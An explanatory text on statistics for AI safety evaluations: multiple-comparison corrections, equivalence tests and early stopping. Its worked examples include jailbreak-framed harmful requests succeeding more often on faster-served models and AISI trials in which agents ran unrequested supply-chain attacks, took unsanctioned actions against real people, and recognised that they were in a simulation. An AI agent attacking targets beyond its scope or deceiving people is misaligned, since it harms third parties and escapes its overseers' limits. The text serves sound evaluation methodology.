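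A weak rise is a good reason to run a larger experiment, particularly when the potential harm is serious and extra prompts cost little, but it doesn't justify writing that compliance increases with the number of harmful examples. A fair report of the invented result would state that compliance rose from 2 in 20 to 5 in 20 over four levels, an average of 5 percentage points per level (95% interval −2 to 12 points, p = 0.19). The interval shows how little the experiment settled, since it includes both no trend and a rise of more than 30 points from the first level to the last.

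The follow-up should be large enough to detect a smaller slope than the first experiment found, because researchers are more likely to pursue results that chance has exaggerated. If the true rates rose only from 10% to 17.5%, reaching 80% power would take about 300 prompts per level instead of 91. Analysing the new data separately avoids counting the encouraging first result twice.

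## Many comparisons and claims of no change: a 2026 test of faster model serving

Dai and Patel tightened their significance threshold because they ran six tests on each model. The more comparisons a study makes, the more of them look significant by chance. A study with many comparisons will usually also include some where nothing seems to have changed. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems and includes enough counts for readers to redo the analysis.

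A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each word or word fragment through only a few of them. Companies that run these models can speed them up by using even fewer experts, and they usually check only whether the answers stay accurate.

To test whether the faster models also comply with harmful requests more often, the team took 472 requests from HarmBench and a similar set, StrongREJECT. They presented each request in three framings: plain, and inside two published jailbreak templates, refusal suppression and prefix injection. Seven models answered every request in every framing at temperature zero, once with their usual number of experts and once with about two thirds as many. A judge model, Llama Guard 3, labelled the answers. Seven models and three framings give 21 paired comparisons. The table lists the 11 with a p-value below 0.05, with 95% bootstrap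 intervals.

| Model | Framing | Usual rate | Change (points) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Refusal suppression | 46.6% | +18.4 | 14.4 to 22.7 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| OLMoE | Refusal suppression | 24.2% | +9.5 | 6.4 to 12.9 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Qwen3-30B | Prefix injection | 5.5% | −3.6 | −5.5 to −1.9 | 0.00008 |
| Qwen3-30B | Refusal suppression | 10.0% | −4.2 | −6.4 to −2.1 | 0.00018 |
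| Qwen1.5-MoE | Prefix injection | 79.9% | +6.8 | 3.2 to 10.2 | 0.00026 |
| Moonlight-16B | Refusal suppression | 86.9% | −5.3 | −8.1 to −2.5 | 0.00035 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Refusal suppression | 43.6% | +6.6 | 2.5 to 10.6 | 0.0019 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | Prefix injection | 58.5% | +6.8 | 2.5 to 10.8 | 0.0020 |
| Moonlight-16B | Plain | 37.3% | −4.9 | −7.8 to −1.9 | 0.0022 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Plain | 12.3% | +3.4 | 1.3 to 5.5 | 0.0025 |
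| OLMoE | Prefix injection | 30.9% | +5.3 | 1.1 to 9.5 | 0.018 |

The p-values come from exact McNemar tests, which compare the number of prompts that flipped in each direction. For Qwen1.5-MoE under refusal suppression, 101 requests flipped from refusal to compliance and 14 flipped back. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by less than two points in the models the team checked, so a company that looked only at accuracy would have missed the drop in refusals.

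However, four of the 11 changes were towards safety. Under refusal suppression, the average change across the seven models is 3.6 points, with a t interval from about −4 to 11. Using fewer experts clearly weakens refusals in some models, but these results don't show that it generally does. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend testing each model separately.

### Twenty-one chances of a false alarm

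If using fewer experts had no effect, 21 independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 66% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²¹).

The true chance of at least one false alarm in this study is probably lower. The same requests recur in all 21 comparisons, so the tests are not independent and false alarms tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of seeing any. Exact tests on small counts also produce false alarms less than 5% of the time. For example, GPT-OSS-20B had no flips under prefix injection, so that test could not produce a false alarm.

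Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also measured how often false alarms occur. They ran each unchanged model four more times with the requests in a different order, which changes the rounding and so flips some labels. Of the 84 resulting comparisons, four had p-values below 0.05, close to the 4.2 expected by chance. Two of the four shared the same model, framing and first run, so one unusual first run can cause several false alarms.

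An eighth model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, gave an even more misleading result. One rerun of the unchanged model scored 3.6 points below the first run (p = 0.0005). All four reruns scored below the first run, which must have been unusually high. A researcher with only that first run would have compared every later change against a baseline that was too high.

### Holm's correction on five p-values

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 21 tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/21, or about 0.0024. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, even if the tests depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

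*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) describes a method that gives the same protection with less loss of power. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. If it is at or below that threshold, the researcher compares the next with 0.05/(m − 1), then the one after with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on. When a p-value exceeds its threshold, the researcher stops and counts that result and all those with larger p-values as non-significant.

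To see why this works, suppose m₀ of the m comparisons have no true difference. Just before the first false alarm, all m₀ are still on the list, so the threshold at that step is at most 0.05/m₀. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of those m₀ p-values to fall below 0.05/m₀, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) extends this reasoning to a wide class of step-by-step procedures.

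A third approach controls the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among results a researcher declares significant. The standard method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, compares the i-th smallest p-value with a threshold of 0.05 × i/m. The researcher finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, then declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. The table applies both methods to an invented list of five p-values.

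| p-value | Holm's threshold | False-discovery threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.021 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.035 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| 0.400 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

Only the first result passes Bonferroni's method, because the threshold stays at 0.01. Two pass Holm's method, which stops at the p-value of 0.021. Four pass the false-discovery method, but its guarantee is weaker. A researcher who accepts 100 results under it can expect up to five of them to be wrong, whereas Holm's method limits the chance of even one error to 5%. The false-discovery method also requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways, which Holm's does not.

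Of the 21 real comparisons, nine show a significant change under Bonferroni's method, ten under Holm's and 11 under the false-discovery method. Holm's method adds DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rise on plain requests, whose p-value of 0.0025 is just above Bonferroni's threshold. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method uniformly better than Bonferroni's, and they are right that there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni's. They suggest that researchers neglected Holm's method because he described it in terms of accepting and rejecting hypotheses. They present it instead as a way to adjust p-values. They multiply the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, m, the next smallest by m − 1 and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, they raise it to match.

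The result also depends on which tests a researcher groups together. OLMoE's rise under prefix injection has an adjusted p-value of 0.19 across all 21 tests but 0.035 across OLMoE's own three, which would be significant. Dai and Patel corrected within each model, as a company planning to run only OLMoE might reasonably do. Grouping all 21 is better for a paper whose summary picks out the worst-affected models. Either choice is defensible if the researcher makes it before seeing the p-values.

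### Planned tests and later discoveries

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the 21 tests confirmatory, meaning they specified the comparison, test and correction in advance. They label nearly all their other tests exploratory. An exploratory p-value is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many other patterns the researchers would have reported if they had seen them.

The most interesting exploratory finding is a difference between models that rescale the weights of the experts they use, so that the total stays constant, and models that don't. Under refusal suppression, all five models that don't rescale became significantly more compliant at some reduced number of experts, compared with one of the four that do. Fisher's test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.048, but it uses the same data that suggested the pattern, and each model had two or three chances to show a rise. The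 pattern is a good hypothesis to test on new models.

The confirmatory tests were not entirely planned in advance either. The team reports that it chose the 21 tests after the first two models had run. Among the 15 tests on the other five models, six changes are significant under Holm's method, and only two of those are rises.

A later experiment makes up for much of this weakness. The team collected 889 new requests and chose the analysis on 28 October 2026, before generating any answers. Under refusal suppression, using fewer experts raised compliance by 21.4 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, 5.8 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10.3 for OLMoE. The largest adjusted p-value was 0.0002. These three increases are therefore very unlikely to result from selective analysis.

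### Two human readers and a biased judge

Correcting for the number of tests can't fix a faulty judge. Two people labelled 587 answers without knowing which condition had produced each one, including every pair of answers that had flipped under refusal suppression for Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They agreed on whether an answer was harmful 97.3% of the time.

By the human labels, Qwen1.5-MoE's rise was 13.6 points (95% interval 9.5 to 19.1), compared with 18.4 by Llama Guard's. Llama Guard caught 98.8% of the harmful answers but correctly cleared only 66.9% of the others. If those error rates had been the same in both conditions, it would have measured a rise of only about 8.9 points. Its estimate was too high because the model gave more vague or partial answers with fewer experts, and Llama Guard usually counted those as harmful. Its false alarms rose from 19.2% to 24.0% of requests,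 and this 4.8-point increase accounts for the whole gap between the two estimates.

The human labels show a rise of only 2.5 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite (p = 0.088), or 4.7 points if partial answers count as harmful (p = 0.007). Whether this model became more dangerous on the original requests depends partly on what counts as harm. The human labels cover only these two models, so the other changes were measured by automated judges alone.

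### A non-significant result does not show safety

The paper's remedy is to run all the usual experts while the model reads the request and writes its first eight tokens, then switch to fewer. With this remedy, none of the three affected models differed significantly from its original version on the 472 requests under refusal suppression. That alone would be weak evidence that the remedy works, since a test can miss a real rise.

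*Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions* (Tango, 1998) describes this mistake in a medical trial that compared two ways of disinfecting contact lenses in 44 patients. Both methods worked for 43 patients, and only one worked for the remaining patient. The investigators got a p-value of 0.5 and concluded that the methods were equivalent. Tango calls this inference unacceptable. He found that the newer method could be up to 9.6 percentage points less effective, which would be acceptable only to someone willing to tolerate a loss of ten points.

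An equivalence test reverses the usual starting assumption that nothing changed. The researcher fixes a margin, the smallest change that would matter, and assumes that the true change is at least that large. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues chose 3 points in either direction. One test is for ruling out a rise of 3 points or more and a second is for ruling out a fall that large, each at the 5% level. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

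A non-inferiority test uses only the upper limit, because a safety team has no reason to object if the new version complies less. The team planned this test for the 889 new requests. The table shows both sets of results for the remedy.

| Model | Change on 472 requests | 90% interval | Change on 889 requests | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | −0.6 | −2.6 to 1.2 | +0.6 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +0.6 | −1.6 to 2.9 | +2.6 | 4.4 |
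| OLMoE | +1.3 | −0.6 to 3.2 | +0.8 | 2.1 |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite narrowly met the margin on the first set and failed on the second, while OLMoE did the reverse. The team had chosen the number of protected fragments using the first set, which may have made the remedy look better there than it was. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's confidence limits on the second set imply a p-value of about 0.02 for an ordinary test of whether any rise remains, so the remedy probably removed only part of the problem in that model. The remedy can also make the problem worse. With it, Ling-lite-1.5 was 12.5 points more compliant than the original under prefix injection, compared with 6.8 points without it.

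After Holm's correction, 11 of the 21 original comparisons showed no significant change. Based on their published flips, eight of these 11 meet the 3-point rule and three don't. One of the three is the comparison for Ling-lite-1.5 under refusal suppression, where the rise was only 0.8 points but the interval runs from −2.3 to 4.0, so the result is inconclusive.

A model can meet the margin even when its answers to individual requests change. On plain requests, 14 of Qwen1.5-MoE's answers flipped to compliance and 14 to refusal, so the net change was zero. Only nine labels flipped when the team reran the original model, so using fewer experts did alter which requests the model refused. A fixed margin in percentage points also allows a large relative increase when harm is rare. Qwen3-30B complied with 1.3% of plain requests, and a rise of just under 3 points would more than triple that rate.

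Studies of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, raise the same issue. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) found no significant change in how often 8-bit models refused 250 safe prompts. The largest change was 3.6 percentage points, so that model could not pass an equivalence test with a 3-point margin, even though its change was not significant. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) uses informal bands of a few points and advises readers who need a certified claim of equivalence to run a formal test.

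### Why 50 prompts cannot meet a 3-point margin

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used Tango's interval for the equivalence tests. It does for a paired difference what Wilson's does for a single rate. Suppose f of n prompts flip to compliance and r flip to refusal. The interval keeps every possible true change δ for which

|f − r − nδ| ≤ z√(n(q_f + q_r − δ²)),

where q_f and q_r are the rates of the two kinds of flip that best fit the data while differing by exactly δ. For a 90% interval, z is 1.645.

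If no prompt flips, the ordinary formula gives an interval of zero width, as it did for R1's 50 successes in 50. Tango's does not. For a positive δ, the best-fitting rates are q_f = δ and q_r = 0, so the condition becomes nδ ≤ z√(nδ(1 − δ)). Solving for δ, and doing the same for negative values, gives limits of

±z²/(n + z²).

| Prompts | 90% limits with no flips |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±21.3 points |
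| 20 | ±11.9 points |
| 50 | ±5.1 points |
| 88 | ±3.0 points |
| 472 | ±0.6 points |

With 50 prompts, a researcher can't show equivalence within 3 points even if every label stays the same. That takes at least 88 prompts, or 147 if one label flips. Even 88 is slightly too low, because Tango's method is an approximation. If a change made 3% of prompts flip to compliance and none flip back, 88 prompts would show no flips 6.9% of the time, which is more than the intended 5%. Getting below 5% takes 99 prompts.

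Real comparisons nearly always contain flips, if only from rounding. If a share d of the prompts flips and the true net change is zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin M takes about

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d / M².

If 5% of prompts flip and the margin is 3 points, the required sample is about 476 prompts, almost exactly the number in the study. If 10% flip, it rises to about 950.

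### Which mistake costs more

Corrections such as Holm's protect against false alarms but make real changes easier to miss. Many researchers accept that trade-off because a false discovery misleads others. But *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argued that in safety testing, a missed rise in harm may be much worse than a false alarm.

An invented example shows how much power a correction for multiple comparisons can remove. Suppose there is a true rise of 5 percentage points in 4 of 21 comparisons and no true change in the other 17. Each comparison uses 472 prompts, and 15% of them flip in the 4 with a rise. Each of those 4 tests has 81% power without correction and 42% at the Bonferroni threshold.

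| Threshold | Real rises missed | False alarms about a rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.0024 | 2.3 | 0.02 |

On average, the correction prevents 0.4 false alarms and causes about 1.6 extra misses, so it is worthwhile only if a false alarm is at least about four times as bad as a miss. Holm's method would miss slightly fewer rises, but the trade-off would be similar. If only one of the 21 comparisons has a real rise, the correction prevents 0.5 false alarms and causes 0.4 extra misses, so it is worthwhile even if the two mistakes are about equally bad.

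Strict thresholds are therefore easiest to justify when real problems are rare and there are many comparisons. At the usual threshold, a company that made 1,000 comparisons with no real changes would get about 25 false warnings of a rise. Its engineers might delay harmless improvements or learn to ignore warnings, including real ones.

Retesting avoids much of this conflict. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that a full test of one model, with 472 requests in three framings, takes minutes on one graphics card. A team could use the 5% threshold as a first screen and then retest each apparent rise. The retest must use new requests, because a false alarm caused by the original choice of requests could recur if they were reused. In the example, a real rise would pass both stages 65% of the time, compared with 42% under Bonferroni, and the chance that any false alarm would pass both is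 about 1%.

A non-inferiority test is better for deciding whether to release a faster model than any adjustment to the ordinary threshold. The company must show that harm has not risen by more than the margin, so a small test leads to failure instead of false reassurance. If the company must pass all 21 comparisons, it doesn't need to correct for their number, because a model that is worse by the full margin in any one comparison has at most a 5% chance of passing it, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing all 21.

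Requiring a model to pass all 21 comparisons can mean rejecting safe models. If each comparison has 80% power and the comparisons are independent, a model with no change would pass all 21 only about 1% of the time. Raising that pass rate to 80% requires 99% power in each comparison. If 5% of labels flip, this takes about 870 requests per comparison, compared with about 340 for a single test with 80% power.

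## Tests with ten runs: UK AISI's trials of AI agents

Testing a model took only minutes in the study of faster model serving, but tests of AI agents, which work through long tasks by running programs and reacting to the results, take far longer. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test in which agents tried to take control of a simulated company network. The median successful run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that rate, 100 runs would cost about $43,000 and take nearly six months if run one after another.

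Limiting how much computing the agent may use would make each run cheaper, but it would also change what the test measures. AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that tests with fixed computing budgets can systematically underestimate the abilities of newer agents. Realistic tasks are also hard to build. AISI needed a security company's help to make the December network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review it. A typical result therefore comes from about ten runs, each scored as a success or failure, on one or two tasks.

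### From 3 in 10 to 6 in 10

Tests of agents' capabilities raise the same statistical problems as tests of their refusals. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step exercise on a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) completed it in 6 of 10, as Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported. The table also includes the newer checkpoint's result on a second exercise, Cooling Tower, and the results of the December test, Zero Energy.

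| Model | Exercise | Successes | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Mythos Preview, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The older checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones and the newer one in 6 of 10, but the difference is not statistically significant (Fisher's test, p = 0.37). The Newcombe interval for the 30-point difference runs from −12 to 60 points. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes for a significant result, since 8 gives a p-value of 0.07. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, a test would need about 40 runs per checkpoint to have 80% power.

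The second exercise, Cooling Tower, strengthens the case that the newer checkpoint was better, because no earlier model had completed it. If the April checkpoint made ten attempts and failed them all, comparing the two checkpoints on Cooling Tower alone would give a p-value of 0.21, and an exact test combining both exercises would give 0.07. This is suggestive evidence from only two simulated networks. AISI has broader evidence of progress from a separate set of cyber tasks, where the length of the tasks that leading models can complete has doubled every few months.

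A few runs are enough to detect a very large difference. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Even if it had made only two attempts, Fisher's test against 12 successes in 12 would give a p-value of 0.011.

The perfect scores have weaknesses that more runs would not fix. In every run, a setup error gave the Astra models more initial access than AISI intended, so the intervals in the table describe success with that advantage. An infrastructure problem also cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Leaving that run out is reasonable if the problem was unrelated to how the run was going, but slow runs are exposed to such problems for longer and may be more likely to fail. Counting the run as a failure would lower the interval to 65–99%.

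### 29.2% of how many runs?

In September 2026 AISI published a test of whether agents attack targets they weren't asked to attack. The agents were given a difficult security exercise in which everything, including the internet, was simulated. GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage of an unrequested attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

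The percentages don't show how many runs they are based on. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, each run five times, though GPT-5.5 was tested on only some of them. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 29.2% matches exactly 146 attacks in 500 runs. No count out of 500 gives GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3%, so a few of its runs were probably unusable. About 31 attacks in 495 runs would give that rate.

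If all the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the gap of about 23 points would run from 18 to 27 points. But the five runs of each scenario resemble one another. In the extreme case where all five always agree, each model has only 100 independent results, and the interval widens to between 13 and 33 points. Accounting for the fact that both models faced the same scenarios would probably narrow it. Even the wider interval excludes zero, so the finding that GPT-6 Astra has a higher rate on scenarios like these holds whatever the correlation between runs.

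The choice of scenarios probably explains little of the gap. Ten of the 100 were those that had most often drawn the behaviour from GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and none were chosen this way for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 26 of its 50 runs on those ten. If these runs are part of the 500, it attacked in 120 of its 450 runs on the other 90 scenarios, or 26.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on those 90 would be only about 7%, even if all its attacks came from them.

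Souly and colleagues then reran the ten scenarios with an added line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Fisher's test on the runs gives a p-value of about 0.000002, but there are only ten scenarios. Each scenario can account for at most five attacks, so a net fall of 22 means that at least five scenarios improved. If exactly five improved and the rest stayed the same, the p-value for a claim about other scenarios would be 0.063. If all ten improved, it would be 0.002. The effect is almost certainly real on these ten scenarios, but readers need the attack counts for each scenario to judge how far it extends to others.

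### What the scenarios represent

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the same evaluation on eight models, with two to five runs per scenario for each model. The attack rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the September figures. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had the highest rate, at 60%. Anthropic's later model, Opus 5.5, made no attacks in 300 runs. The upper bound on its true rate is 1% if the runs are independent and 3% if the three runs of each scenario always have the same outcome.

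Some of the rates are too low because runs ended before an attack could finish. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 attacked in 8% of runs, but 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on how much text the model could process. An unfinished run counts as a run without an attack, so models that write more can appear safer.

A language model wrote the 100 scenarios, following instructions that included which situations were likely to draw out the behaviour. The 29.2% therefore applies to difficult security exercises of this type and is not the share of ordinary agent work that would end in an attack. Running each scenario 50 times instead of five would not change that, or show how the agents behave when they take their surroundings to be real. In the second study, 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a statement from the model that the results it received were fabricated, compared with 24% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, so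 part of the gap between them could come from recognising the simulation.

In the same study, Järviniemi and colleagues took the record of a real incident, edited the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed its work, and ran each version 25 times in simulation. When the summary included 16 clarifications that the target was a real person outside the exercise, the model continued its attack in all 25 runs. When it also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a Wilson interval of 4% to 30%). The experiment helps show what influenced the model in this incident, but it can't give the rate for other tasks.

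### Count runs, not actions

The incident happened in July 2026, during an exercise in which AISI deliberately gave agents access to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Seven models took part. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. There were 19 such actions, but dividing 19 by 122 to get 15.6% doesn't give the percentage of runs with an unsanctioned action, because one run can contain several. The number of actions also depends on how finely someone divides an agent's behaviour. For example, creating three fake accounts could count as one action or three. Testers define a run before they see what happens, and each run either contains an unsanctioned action or doesn't.

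The choice of unit also changes the comparison between models.

| What is counted | Mythos 5 (43 runs) | GPT-5.6 Sol (35 runs) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 17 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Runs with at least one action | 9 | 1 | 0.020 |

The first p-value is calculated as if the 19 actions were independent events, each with a 43 in 78 chance of falling in a Mythos 5 run. But an agent that has started to deceive someone is likely to take further steps towards the same goal, so one decision can produce many actions. Fisher's test on the runs avoids this error and gives a p-value ten times larger.

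Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages and materials that later agents used, so an unsanctioned action in one run could make others more likely. AISI writes that the actions arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. If all nine Mythos 5 runs had the same origin, the incident would amount to one independent event each for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is no evidence of a difference between the models. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible within its rules, and these may not have been spread evenly across the models. The later simulation is much better evidence that Mythos 5 is more prone to this behaviour, because both models faced the same scenarios and the agents could not affect one another.

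The remaining five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, about nine per model. With nine clean runs, a model's true rate could still be as high as 28%.

Actions are still worth reporting, because an agent that takes ten harmful steps may do more damage than one that takes a single step. But the number of runs, not the number of actions, determines how precisely we can estimate how often runs are affected.

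### Stopping when a result looks striking

AISI ended all the runs of the July exercise within an hour of the alert. That was right for safety, but it meant that the results influenced the number of runs. Stopping after a striking event tends to inflate its apparent frequency. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs and a tester stops at the first case. The tester will sometimes stop after two or three runs and report a rate of 50% or 33%. Over many such tests, the reported rate averages about 16%, three times the true rate. The bias is smaller when the tester stops after more cases. If AISI had stopped at the tenth affected run, the standard correction would use 9/121 instead of 10/122, which lowers the rate only from 8.2% to 7.4%.

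Stopping early also raises the false-positive rate of a significance test. Suppose an older agent is known from many runs to succeed 30% of the time, and a new version is no better. A researcher who makes ten runs and tests once, looking only for an improvement, needs six successes for a significant result, which has a 4.7% chance of happening. A researcher who tests after every run and stops at the first significant result has a 7.7% chance of a false positive within the same ten runs, because three successes in the first three runs are enough. In all of these false positives, the observed success rate is at least 60%, twice the true rate.

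The false-positive rate rises with the number of looks at the data. In large samples, a two-sided test at the usual 5% threshold has a false-positive rate of about 8% with two evenly spaced looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Testing early and stopping if the result is significant is especially tempting with long agent runs, because results arrive one at a time over days and each further run costs money.

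*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) cites the principle that Bayesian conclusions remain valid regardless of the stopping rule, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the data. This is true if the prior is reasonable, but following the principle doesn't keep the false-positive rate at 5%. After three successes in three runs, an analyst who initially treated all success rates as equally likely would be 99% sure that the new agent's rate was above 30%. An analyst who knew that new versions are often no better than old ones should be much less sure.

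### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Pilditch works at AISI, and his paper introduces optstop, free software that decides during a test when to stop. It looks at how precise an estimate is and not at whether the result is striking. After each batch of answers, a hierarchical Bayesian model computes a credible interval for the success rate. Sampling stops when

W < δ,

where W is the width of the 97% interval and δ is a target that the tester sets, such as 0.05 (5 percentage points). The rule applies at two levels, so the software can stop repeating one item while it continues with others, or stop a whole combination of model and task. If the interval stays wide, a second rule stops sampling when its width has almost ceased to shrink.

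Pilditch tested the software in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score (yes-or-no, rating scale and continuous) with low, middling and high performance. In each setting, the model attempted about 200 items ten times each (ten "epochs"), for a total of about 2,000 trials. The software ran in "shadow mode", which completes every trial but records where it would have stopped, so that the shortened test can be compared directly with the full one. Stopping early would have saved between 57.2% and 97.3% of the trials and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

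The largest savings came from continuous scores, which carry more information per trial. For the yes-or-no scores common in safety tests, savings ranged from 59% to 84%. Large savings are also easier to achieve against a baseline of ten attempts at every item, since extra runs of the same items soon add little. The shortened tests did not always reach the 5-point target. In the yes-or-no test where the model succeeded about half the time, a saving of at least 59% leaves at most 812 trials. Even 812 independent trials would give a 97% interval about 7.6 points wide, so the second rule probably ended that test.

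The intervals can also be too narrow. In a separate simulation of yes-or-no data, 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. An interval that is too narrow will also reach its target width too soon.

Rare events are a harder problem for any stopping rule based on interval width, because the interval narrows quickly when no harmful actions occur. In a simple model with a uniform prior and no differences between items, the 97% interval is narrower than 5 percentage points after 68 runs without a harmful action. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs would produce such a result about half the time. The software therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target whenever the estimated rate is below 1%. In the simple model, stopping then takes 348 runs without a harmful action, and the chance of missing a 1% rate entirely falls to 3%.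 For a rate of 0.1%, the chance is still 71%.

None of the nine settings tested this safeguard, because the lowest success rate among them was about 5%, but Pilditch examined it separately. Testers who care about a rare harm can also set a tighter target, since an interval of 5 percentage points is too wide to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 1%.

Pilditch acknowledges that stopping early saves less in smaller tests, though AISI notes that cutting even a few long and expensive trials can be worthwhile. Ten runs of one task cannot meet a 5-point target. Even if all ten succeeded, the 97% interval would be about 27 points wide in the simple model, so the precision rule would never end such a test early.
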